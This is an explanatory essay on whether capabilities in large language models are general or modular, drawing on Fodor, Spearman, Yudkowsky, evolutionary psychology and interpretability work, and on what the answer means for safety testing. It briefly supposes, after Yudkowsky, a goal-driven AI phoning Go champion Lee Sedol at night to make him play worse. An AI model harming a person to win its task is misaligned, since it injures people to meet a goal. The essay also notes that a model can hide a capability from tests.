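# Whether capabilities in large AI models are general or modular, and what that means for safety testing

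## What modules, domains and capabilities are

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text. The same program can answer questions, write software, translate, plan and argue. Researchers disagree about how these skills are related. A domain is a family of tasks with a common subject matter, such as arithmetic or cyber security. On the general-ability view, one shared ability accounts for most of a model's performance in every domain. On the separate-capabilities view, different domains rely on largely different mechanisms. On the joint-growth view, skills improve together because they have common causes or overlap a little, without a single ability underlying them all.

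The disagreement matters for safety testing because it affects how much developers can infer about dangers they haven't tested. Suppose a developer tests a new model for two dangers, help with biological weapons and help with breaking into computers, and finds neither. If one shared ability drives all capabilities, this result is some evidence that the model is also weak at persuading people, carrying out long plans, and working in domains nobody thought to list, but if the machinery is separate, the result is very little evidence about any of these.

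A domain-restricted evaluation is a safety test that covers only a fixed list of domains, and these lists tend to be short. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers always requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers are also expected to identify other risks themselves.

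### Capability and disposition

A model may get a clean result on a safety test because it lacks the skill being tested, or because it has the skill but doesn't use it.

A model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (Harding and Sharadin, *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, 2024). The philosophers Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not want to assume that a model is an agent. To test for a capability, an evaluator has to choose a set of queries and decide what counts as success on each. This is easy for adding two-digit numbers, where the queries are pairs of numbers and success is the right sum.

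Other cases are harder. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If a tester shows Kevin only vases from the Yuan dynasty, the result is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. A developer who tests a model on biology and hacking and then wonders about persuasion faces much the same problem, except that nobody knows how alike those domains are.

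Failing a test is also weaker evidence about a capability than passing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it. A model can have the competence and still fail because the prompt was poor or it lacked a tool.

A disposition is what a model tends to do when it has several options. Many papers call this a propensity, and CSET reports that the European code treats propensities as a source of risk distinct from capabilities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 propensities, including risk aversion, cooperativeness and Machiavellianism.

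The two also behave differently in the mathematics of testing. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of examinations, in which the chance of success on an item is

σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of whoever takes the test, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half when ability equals difficulty. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

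σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)),

with a scaling factor to bring the peak up to 1. Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless agent takes the third and an over-cautious one takes the first, and both miss the best option even if both can do the sum.

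They also describe a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which is likely to do badly on persuasion tasks. Its low score would look the same as that of a system that could not persuade anybody, but a modest change in training or instructions could make the first system dangerous.

Three broad kinds of capability recur in the debate. Technical competence is skill in mathematics, programming, science and engineering. A typical task is to fix a bug in a program so that it passes its tests. Social competence is skill in working out what people believe, want and feel, and in influencing them. It includes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and use them to predict behaviour. A typical task is to read a short story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them to a shelf, and to say where Anna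 will look first. Strategic competence is skill in pursuing a goal when other agents respond to one's actions. The board game Diplomacy is a good test of it because players negotiate alliances in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously.

Diplomacy also requires social competence, and writing a convincing phishing email takes some social and some technical competence. The three labels are a way to sort tasks, and they may or may not correspond to anything inside a model.

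### Fodor's modules

The word "module" entered this debate from the philosophy of mind. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor used nine features to describe a type of mental system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses these features in groups.

Modules are automatic, so a native speaker of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise. They are fast, typically taking half a second or less, and their outputs are "shallow", using categories like *dog* or *chair* rather than *proton*. They have a fixed place in the brain and break down in characteristic ways, as when some people lose the ability to recognise faces and little else. Modules develop on a regular schedule. For example, children produce single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24. The rest of the mind has little access to modules' inner workings,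 so a listener understands a sentence without being able to inspect the steps. The remaining two features are domain specificity and information encapsulation, and most of the argument about AI concerns these.

A system is domain specific to the extent that it deals with a narrow range of subject matter. Fodor's candidates for such systems were narrower than the five senses. They included systems for colour, visual shape, the grammar of a sentence, and faces.

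An encapsulated system can use only its input and its own store of information, not information held elsewhere in the mind. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

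A system can have either feature without the other. A program that answers only questions about tax, but can search every library in the world to do so, is domain specific but not encapsulated. A program that draws conclusions on any subject, but can consult only the premises a user types in, is encapsulated but not domain specific.

For Fodor, a system counts as modular if it has most of the nine features to an appreciable degree, though encapsulation is close to essential. He applied the idea to perception and language and denied that reasoning and belief work this way. Later writers, notably the philosopher Peter Carruthers, extended modularity to the whole mind by dropping encapsulation and several other features. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it "has modules". In the loose sense, a module is a part of a mind or network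 specialised for one domain; the strict sense also requires that the part work without access to information held elsewhere in the system.

### Three questions inside one word

Someone who calls a model modular might mean that its skills vary independently, so that a score in one domain is a poor predictor of the score in another. Researchers test this by comparing many models on many tests. The claim might instead be that a model learns its skills independently, which researchers test by measuring transfer, the change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. Or the claim might be that different skills use different parts of the network. Researchers test this by ablation, which means disabling or replacing a part and seeing which abilities suffer. If the damage impairs one ability and spares another, they have found a dissociation. If a second kind of damage does the reverse,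 they have found a double dissociation.

Different tests of whether two skills are separate can give different answers. Suppose a machine has one network for French, another for algebra, and a switch that sends each question to the right one. Each year the manufacturer releases a new version with both networks enlarged. French and algebra scores rise together across versions, so the skills do not vary independently. Yet training the machine further in French, or removing its French network, does not affect its algebra.

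Typing and playing the piano are close to the opposite case. Both skills use the same fingers, so a broken thumb impairs both, but years of typing do little to improve someone's piano playing, and a group of fast typists need not include a good pianist.

The brain has less artificial examples. Neuroscientists once thought that the fusiform face area handled only faces, but it also responds to cars and birds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Broca's area, long associated with producing speech, also helps people recognise others' actions. Yet some people do lose the ability to recognise faces while keeping other skills. Losing one skill selectively is therefore compatible with skills sharing a good deal in the healthy brain.

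### The parts of a language model

Harding and Sharadin describe the core of a language model as a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Another procedure turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Training sets the strengths of the connections inside that function, which can number in the billions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and for text the task is to predict the next token. They then refine the model through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material such as worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement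 learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, where a task has a checkable answer, on whether the answer is right. Checking answers this way works very well for mathematics and programming but not for tact, because no program can certify that a reply was tactful. The same network may therefore get different amounts and kinds of training in different domains.

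Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Each token in the text has its own long list of numbers, which the network updates layer by layer. The running total is the residual stream. A layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each of them, as the Transformer Circuits Thread explains, "reads" from the stream and "writes" its result back by addition. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this to the stream x:

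x → x + Attention(x), and then x → x + MLP(x).

Attention heads mostly move information between positions in the text, while MLP blocks do more of the processing at each position, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. In the story about Anna's keys, a head might carry the word "drawer" forward to the point where the model has to name a place. An MLP block consists of many small units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own contribution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the additive design lets researchers break the model's computation down into the contributions of single components. A circuit is the set of parts found to be causally responsible for a model's performance on a task.

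This wiring does not enforce encapsulation. Every component adds its output to the same running total, so, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, any component can in principle influence any later one, even many layers further on. A grammar component that could not access the model's knowledge of chemistry would have to acquire that restriction through training.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the residual stream to a wide radio band in which each component sends and receives on its own frequencies. Two components tuned to different frequencies hardly affect each other, even though they share the band. A transformer's design allows for either one general mechanism or many separate ones, so the only way to find out which is present is to study trained models.

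One variant, the mixture-of-experts model, seems at first sight to have built-in modules. Each layer replaces the single MLP block with parallel sub-networks called experts, commonly between 8 and 128 of them. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. Such a model may use only 2–15% of its connections on any one token. The name "expert" suggests that one sub-network handles medicine and another handles law.

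In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested that picture with a tool that breaks a network's activity down into fine-grained features, each tied to a recognisable topic or pattern. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and sorted them by meaning, each into one of about 50 groups. If every expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group. In two models, they fell into about 11 on average. Random assignment would give about 17, so the experts keep some thematic unity, and expecting a single group is perhaps too strict, since medicine alone might cover several. Even so, most experts look like bundles of loosely related or unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues suggest this is because topics that rarely appear in the same text can share an expert without interfering with each other.

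Specialisation is clearer in individual neurons than in whole experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most when a model processed a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Across six models, the neurons identified from two different samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74%. For samples of different kinds, the overlap was 15–24%, still well above the roughly 6% expected by chance. These neurons were in experts that also served other domains.

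The format of the task also mattered. When Zhou and colleagues kept the subject the same but switched between multiple-choice questions and free writing, the overlap was only about 35%, compared with more than 60% when the format stayed fixed. A network's divisions, if it has any, may therefore not match the categories in a safety test.

### Correlation and the general factor

Most knowledge about these models' skills comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When many models have taken the same two benchmarks, a researcher can calculate the correlation between the scores, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on the other, close to 0 if the scores are unrelated, and negative if models that do well on one tend to do poorly on the other.

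Suppose fifty models take tests in algebra, programming and stories like the one about Anna's keys. The correlations between their scores (the figures are invented) are 0.72 for algebra and programming, 0.63 for algebra and the stories, and 0.56 for programming and the stories. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, as these do, the pattern is called a positive manifold.

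A general factor summarizes these correlations with a single hypothetical score for each model. Each test gets a weight, which is its correlation with that score. If the score is all the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their weights. Here, weights of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for the stories fit exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a test's weight gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for algebra, 64% for programming and 49% for the stories. The other 51% of the variation on the stories is unrelated to the general factor.

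The perfect fit is weak evidence for a single factor, because with three tests, some set of three weights will usually match the three correlations. Four tests give six correlations but only four weights, so with four or more tests the one-factor description can fail.

A general factor is also a property of a particular collection of models and tests, and a different collection can yield a different factor. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues cite this dependence as a reason to look for other ways to measure capabilities. The factor also need not correspond to any part of any model. Successive versions of the French-and-algebra machine would produce a strong general factor, even though its two halves share only a case.

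A strong general factor can exist among models whose individual profiles are very uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because they excel on hard benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. Correlations depend on how models compare with one another on each test, not on whether the test is easy for people. The best of the fifty models could lead on all three tests and still get a story about a drawer wrong when a six-year-old would get it right.

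## The case for one general ability

The idea that one ability lies behind many skills entered psychology through school marks. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He compared children's rank in schoolwork with how finely they could tell apart musical notes, shades and weights. At a preparatory school for boys he also obtained a ranking for musical talent. These are the correlations among the 22 boys there who took music lessons ("English" covers every lesson taught in English, including history and geography):

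| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Telling notes apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling notes apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Musical talent | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, so this is a positive manifold. The correlations also shrink towards the bottom and the right, with one small exception. A common cause would produce that pattern. If classics depends heavily on the cause and music only moderately, classics will correlate more strongly than music with everything else.

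Four school subjects also allow a check that three tests do not. If each correlation is the product of two weights, one for each subject, then multiplying the correlation between classics and French by the correlation between English and mathematics gives the product of all four weights. The other two ways of pairing the subjects give the same product, so the three results should be equal. They are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close for a sample of 22 boys.

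Spearman went further. Rankings contain errors, and errors drag correlations down, so he corrected for them:

r_true = r_pq / √(r_pp · r_qq).

Here r_pq is the average correlation between one group of tests and another, and r_pp and r_qq are the average correlations within each group. Among 24 village children, rankings of intelligence correlated 0.38 with tests of the senses. The intelligence rankings correlated 0.55 with one another, and the sense tests 0.25. The formula gives slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a real correlation, and a second method gave slightly less. Spearman settled on 1 and concluded that whatever the intelligence rankings had in common was the same thing the sense tests had in common.

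He tested the formula on a case where he knew the correlation should be 1.00. A man and a woman each fired repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated only 0.52 because both often missed, but the formula corrected this to 1.00. But in the village data, the correction nearly triples the raw figure, and it also magnifies any error in the inputs.

Even on Spearman's account, closely related skills shared something beyond the common cause. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the corrected correlation was 0.86, so about a quarter of the variation shared by the two exercises in each language was specific to that language.

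In 1904 Spearman declined to name the cause, writing only of a "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) proposed that the general factor, which he called g, measures a mental energy available to the whole brain. He thought each specific skill had its own "engine", probably a particular group of neurons, which ran on that energy. His evidence was that mental activities compete. People can see about five marbles clearly at a glance but not a dozen. In an experiment by the psychologist Alfred Lehmann, doing arithmetic while pulling on a strength gauge weakened the pull by about a fifth, much as opening a second pipe from a tank reduces the flow through the first.

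This picture is more modular than the phrase "general intelligence" suggests, since a broken engine would disable one skill and leave the others working. It is also a guess about causes, which the correlations alone cannot confirm. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that produces the regularity. Spearman's table is decent evidence for psychometric g, but the case for psychological g needs a different kind of argument.

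### Fodor on reasoning

One such argument comes from Fodor, who is better known for defending modules. It concerns central systems, his term for the parts of the mind that settle what to believe and what to do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, forming beliefs is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may bear on any conclusion. It is also Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. Quine), meaning that how well the evidence supports a belief depends on how the belief fits with everything else the person believes. Modules are encapsulated, so they cannot draw on everything a person knows and believes, and whatever forms beliefs is therefore not a module.

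Suppose a detective finds a man dead on the pavement, four metres from the foot of a ten-metre building. A fall from that height takes about 1.4 seconds, so the man left the roof moving outwards at nearly three metres per second. That is too fast for a slip, so he ran or somebody pushed him. His account books show that his business partner had been stealing from him. Only the two of them had keys to the roof. The police found the roof door locked and the dead man's key in a drawer at home, so it looks as if the partner locked the door.

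The detective has used physics, motive and logic, and could not have listed the relevant subjects in advance. If a locksmith mentions that the door locks itself whenever it slams, the last step of the detective's reasoning fails. Isotropy means that evidence from any subject can matter in this way. A component specialised for physics could calculate the speed of the fall, but it could not identify who was on the roof without access to the account books or the locksmith's remark.

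Suppose someone suggests that the man borrowed his partner's key and took a running jump. This explains the distance, and if the door locks itself, it explains the door too. To choose between the theories, the detective has to judge which is simpler and which upsets less of what she already believes, including her beliefs about whether someone who has just paid for a holiday would jump. She can't find the answer in any single clue, because a theory is simple or conservative only in relation to the rest of her beliefs, which is the Quinean property.

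Fodor used science as his model of thinking. He wrote that botany might constrain astronomy, if only someone could think of a way to connect them. Everyday thinking is presumably less thorough, but his argument only requires it to draw on a fairly wide range of knowledge.

The most promising reply to Fodor is to deny that modules must be encapsulated in his sense. Carruthers does this by distinguishing a system that can use no outside information from one that merely cannot use all of it. Reasoning could consist of modules of the second, weaker kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but points out that it does not affect Fodor's conclusion about his own, stricter modules.

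Still, Fodor's argument does not establish a single general ability. It rules out only reasoning components that cannot use information from the rest of the mind. A mind with a dozen specialised reasoners that all use the same store of knowledge would be consistent with his argument.

### Spears and moon rockets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, bases his argument on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. In *General intelligence*, an entry on the website Arbital, he writes that the two species share about 95% of their DNA and that human brains are only about three times as large, yet humans learn a far greater variety of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure.

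A recent version of the argument appears in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Human ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so natural selection could not have put knowledge of skyscrapers or moon rockets into human genes. Yet humans built both, along with aircraft that fly faster than falcons and submersibles that dive deeper than whales. Whatever selection favoured for ancestral problems must therefore also work on problems that no ancestor had met.

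Yudkowsky thinks that tasks that look very different share much of the same mental work. For example, steering a ship, forging iron and fighting with a spear all involve building long sequences of actions from shorter ones and constantly correcting movement. Someone who knows a little about the brain can see this, but an ancient Greek would have seen little in common between the three. He expects better theories of the mind to reveal more such overlap, so people who judge by appearances will tend to underestimate it.

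Yudkowsky bases his case on the difference between humans and chimpanzees rather than on g. He says that anyone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and should not spend much time on why some pigeons fly better than others. Spearman's table, like the comparison of pigeons, is about differences within one species. The difference between humans and chimpanzees might come from several new procedures in the brain, improvements to old ones, and greater size, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have found a single mechanism. He says nobody knows how many ingredients there are.

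Critics object that people call human intelligence general because they choose the tasks themselves and naturally choose ones humans can do. This objection is fair against any claim of unlimited generality, but weaker against the claim that humans are much more general than chimpanzees. The book's supplement explicitly states that human intelligence is not universal.

A more serious difficulty is that human achievements depend on culture. The engineers who sent people to the moon inherited centuries of mathematics and metalwork. Selection may have made humans good imitators, with accumulated knowledge explaining the rest. But an imitator who can learn metallurgy, algebra and orbital mechanics already has a learning ability that spans domains. The objection therefore suggests that this general ability is more for learning from others than for solving problems alone, but it doesn't show that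 the ability is absent.

### The machine-learning version

Language models learn from text that mixes recipes, contracts, novels and computer programs. Suppose a network develops a procedure for tracking who owns what, or which label currently goes with which value. The procedure improves next-token prediction on contracts, novels and programs, so training on all three strengthens it. Three separate procedures would take up more of the network, and each would have fewer examples to learn from. Training on mixed text should therefore favour procedures that the network can reuse.

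The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the turns to the shops and to her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, avoid traffic, and even start designing streets for another town. When a network trains on far more text than it can memorise, learning something like Beth's map works better than memorising routes.

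The history of language technology offers some support for the idea of one general ability. Researchers used to build specialised systems for tasks such as translation and answering questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that models trained to predict the next token of fairly unfiltered web text overtook such systems on one task after another.

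Epoch AI also gives the general-ability view its modern form, which it calls the "deep" world. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, and when it rises the model gets better at everything. (Epoch AI itself leans slightly towards the alternative, a "contingent" world in which developers have to work on each ability separately.)

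The success of general models does not prove that they have one general ability, because one training method can produce many separate skills. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could play only Go once trained, but the algorithms behind it also learned to play excellent chess and Atari video games. Yudkowsky's argument from evolution is about how widely humans can learn, so its closest counterpart in AI may be the training process. The argument therefore gives less direct support for a general ability inside a finished model.

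### What the view predicts

If one ability accounts for most of the performance across domains, correlations between distant domains should remain when researchers control for obvious outside causes. In a younger group at the village school, Spearman found that children with sharper hearing seemed slightly duller (a correlation of −0.25). The older children heard better, but the schoolmaster had rated the younger ones brighter. After Spearman corrected for errors and removed the effect of age, the correlation became +0.41. The group was too small to establish the new figure, but the reversal shows how much an outside cause can distort a result.

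For AI models, release date is the counterpart of age, since newer models tend to be better at everything. The standard correction is

r = (r_xy − r_xt · r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)),

where x and y are the two scores and t is the date. To take invented figures, suppose two benchmarks correlate 0.80 with each other and 0.85 each with release date. The corrected correlation is only 0.28. The general-ability view needs a substantial correlation to remain after corrections like this one, including corrections for model size and training data.

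Training should also transfer broadly. A model trained further in mathematics should improve at least somewhat at negotiation or at reading people's intentions. Transfer between programming languages would be weak evidence of a general ability, since Spearman showed with Latin and French exercises that neighbouring skills share more than the general factor.

If a model has one general ability, the parts of the network that matter most for mathematics should also matter for social and strategic tasks, so ablating them should impair performance on all three. The test has to exclude parts that every task needs for trivial reasons, such as those that recognise words. A clean double dissociation, in which ablating some parts impairs mathematics but not social reasoning and ablating others does the reverse, would count heavily against a single general ability.

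Spearman's own theory predicts that abilities are correlated, but not that changing one will change the others. The engines in his theory could be improved or removed one at a time, like the two halves of the French-and-algebra machine.

The most important prediction for safety is that models will gain dangerous skills without anyone training for them. Yudkowsky imagines a developer who proposes to build an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He compares this to asking for a driver who can handle blue cars but not red ones. The two skills are nearly the same, so the developer would have to add something specifically to keep the second one out.

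In his other example, AlphaGo could not have telephoned its opponent, Lee Sedol, in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day, because it knew nothing about telephones or sleep. A general system with the goal of winning could learn that its opponent is human, that humans need sleep, and that a ringing phone wakes them. A technical task would have led it to social and strategic competence, though whether it then made the call would depend on its disposition.

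Yudkowsky accepts that some skills are truly separate, since a program without general intelligence mastered Go. He also lists as a seriously held position the idea that an AI could be a superhuman engineer but poor at human psychology. On the general-ability view, such an AI would need only a little more training to become good at psychology too. A failed persuasion test would then be good evidence about the model's current ability, but not about its ability after that training.

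### Perception and language

The main objection is that Fodor considered perception and language modular. If he was right, much of the mind is specialised, and the general-ability view relies on one part of his theory but contradicts another.

Defenders can reply that the exemption may not hold. Speech perception seems to use knowledge of the world. When a cough hides the first sound of a word, listeners who hear "the _eel is on the axle" report "wheel", and those who hear "the _eel is on the orange" report "peel". Sound also seems to influence vision, since people who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes.

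But this evidence is contested. In one experiment, people who threw a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who threw a light one, which suggested that effort had changed what they saw. When researchers told participants in a follow-up study to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared. Effort had probably influenced a judgement that people made after seeing the target.

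A better reply accepts Fodor's division. The capabilities that worry safety testers, such as planning an attack, persuading an official or finding a flaw in a program, all depend on combining knowledge from different areas to reach a goal, which Fodor assigned to the general part of the mind. A defender of one general ability can therefore accept that a language model has separate machinery for grammar or for recognising images, but separate machinery for mathematical and social reasoning would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

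## The case for separate capabilities

Massive modularity is the hypothesis that the mind consists of specialised mechanisms, even for reasoning, planning and making decisions. Its defenders use "module" in the loose sense, so a module for reasoning about people can draw on knowledge held elsewhere in the mind.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the founders of evolutionary psychology, start from problems that human ancestors faced repeatedly, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. Different problems need different solutions. Avoiding something forever after one bad experience is a good rule for strange berries, but applied to friends it would soon leave a person with none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, specialised mechanisms solve recurring problems faster and more reliably than general ones, so natural selection would have produced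 a mind with many of them.

A general reasoner also has too many possibilities to search. With ten possible actions at each of eight steps, there are 100 million plans to compare. A specialist that considers only the two actions that matter for this kind of problem has 256. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) call this combinatorial explosion and attribute it to generality itself, since a method that has to work on every subject can't use facts that hold for only one.

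Carruthers goes further and argues that a mind can finish its thinking in time only if its parts are cut off from some of what the mind knows. The philosopher Richard Samuels replies that a mind can have access to information without using all of it, just as a reader with a library card does not have to read every book. Samuels also doubts that a large set of specialised devices would beat a few general ones running many specialised programs.

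Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, model theory of mind as a small programming language built around words like "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Programs in a specialised language are shorter and faster, and the language rules out certain mistakes, but it is poorly suited to anything outside its domain. Yet programmers usually build such languages as libraries inside a general-purpose one, so specialised knowledge of other minds may also run on general machinery, much as Samuels suggests.

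Fodor raised a different problem. If every module handles one kind of input, something general has to decide which module gets which input. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answers that modules could work like enzymes, which drift among many molecules and react only with those that fit. Modules could share a workspace, each responding only to its own kind of input. A transformer's residual stream, which every component reads from and writes to, could serve as such a workspace.

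Defenders of modularity also need to answer Yudkowsky's example of moon rockets. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber distinguishes between the inputs a module evolved to handle and the inputs that happen to activate it. A face module also responds to masks, portraits and cartoons, so old modules can have new uses as people make new things. This explains rockets less well, because orbital mechanics contradicts much of people's intuition about how objects move.

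Tooby (2015) applied the view to machines in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. He argued that whatever makes a program clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, so intelligence grows by adding "idiot savants" to the collection. He concluded that no master algorithm exists and that intelligence will not simply appear as hardware multiplies. Larger networks trained on more text have since gained a wide range of skills, so the second conclusion now looks wrong.

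The No Free Lunch theorem is a mathematical result related to Tooby's law. No learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, infers that engineers should build problem-specific modules. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those in which the past is no guide to the future. Real problems have much in common, and one method could exploit that across all of them.

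### The card task and cheater detection

The best-known evidence for a reasoning module comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards each describe one person, with a job on one side and an attitude to camping on the other. The visible sides read "biologist", "chemist", "enjoys camping" and "does not enjoy camping". The solver must say which cards need to be turned over to find out whether any of these people break the rule "if a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping".

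Only a biologist who does not enjoy camping breaks the rule, so the cards to turn over are "biologist" and "does not enjoy camping". The "chemist" card is irrelevant. Turning over "enjoys camping" is tempting but can't reveal a violation, because the rule allows chemists to enjoy camping too. Only 5–30% of people pick exactly the right two cards, and people do hardly any better when the rule is about familiar things such as cereal and orange juice.

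The share of people who find the right cards rises to 65–80% when the rule describes an exchange, in which anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Cosmides (1989) proposed an evolutionary explanation in *The logic of social exchange*. Cooperation for mutual benefit cannot last unless people can spot those who take the benefit without giving anything back, so the mind should contain a mechanism for detecting cheaters.

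People do well even on exchange rules they have never met, such as one that offers cassava root in return for a facial tattoo, so familiarity alone does not seem to explain their success. Exchanges don't simply make people more logical either. Under the rule "if you pay £5, you may take a bag of apples", someone looking for cheats should check the people who took apples and the people who did not pay. In strict logic, though, the rule fails only when someone pays and gets no apples. Given rules like this, people choose the cards that would expose a cheat, even though those cards are logically wrong.

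The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed instead that people have a general scheme for all permission rules of the form "if you want to do this, you must first do that". Cosmides and colleagues tested this with an invented tribal law. One group of 25 students checked the rule that anyone going out at night must tie a red volcanic rock around one ankle, and 80% chose correctly. When the law applied to staying home at night, 52% chose correctly, and when it applied to taking out the garbage, 44% did. All three are permission rules, but only going out at night is a benefit. The share of correct answers for the garbage rule rose to 72% when the story made the chore dangerous and the rock a protection. The researchers attribute this to a second specialised system, for precautions.

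Fodor raised a subtler objection in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters* (2000). He argued that a rule about what people must do differs in logical structure from a claim about what they in fact do, so comparing the two would reveal an effect of structure rather than subject matter. Another experiment by Cosmides and colleagues partly answers this, because it kept the rule fixed. The rule was that students assigned to a good school had to live in the town whose taxes paid for it. In the story, volunteers had processed the paperwork, and the experiment varied whether they meant to cheat, whether they had children who would benefit, and whether they could tell which papers belonged to which child. When all three conditions were present, 64% of participants chose the right cards, compared with 46% when two were present and 26% when one or none was.

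Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, offer an account that needs no cheater detector. In their view, people choose the cards that seem relevant once they understand the rule in context. A story about scheming parents draws attention to a child at the good school who lives in the wrong town. Cosmides and colleagues reply that a violation would be most relevant where the school board had tried to prevent cheating, because it would show that those efforts had failed, yet people did worse in that version of the task. Their reply depends on how one measures relevance, which the theory leaves largely open to argument.

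Sperber is himself a leading defender of massive modularity, so the hypothesis does not depend on cheater detection. The card experiments are good evidence that human reasoning is sensitive to subject matter in a very particular way, but weaker evidence for a separate mechanism. One patient with damage to the brain's limbic system lost some ability to reason about exchanges but could still reason about precautions, which looks like a dissociation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such losses come with other social impairments, so the damaged mechanism may serve social reasoning more broadly.

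### Evidence from the brain

Brain damage can impair language and calculation separately. In 2005, the neuropsychologist Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large left-brain injuries and severely impaired grammar. All three could still do basic arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the order of operations depends on the structure of the expression. Other patients lose much of their arithmetic but speak normally. In adults, language and calculation therefore rely on at least partly different brain systems, even though children learn arithmetic largely through language.

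Brain scans of healthy people suggest further divisions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes four networks in the human brain. One handles language, another handles reasoning about other minds, and a third handles reasoning about physical events, such as whether a stack of blocks will fall. The fourth, the multiple-demand network, handles mathematics, logic and computer code. Nearly every healthy brain has the same broad layout, so the layout is unlikely to be an accident of upbringing.

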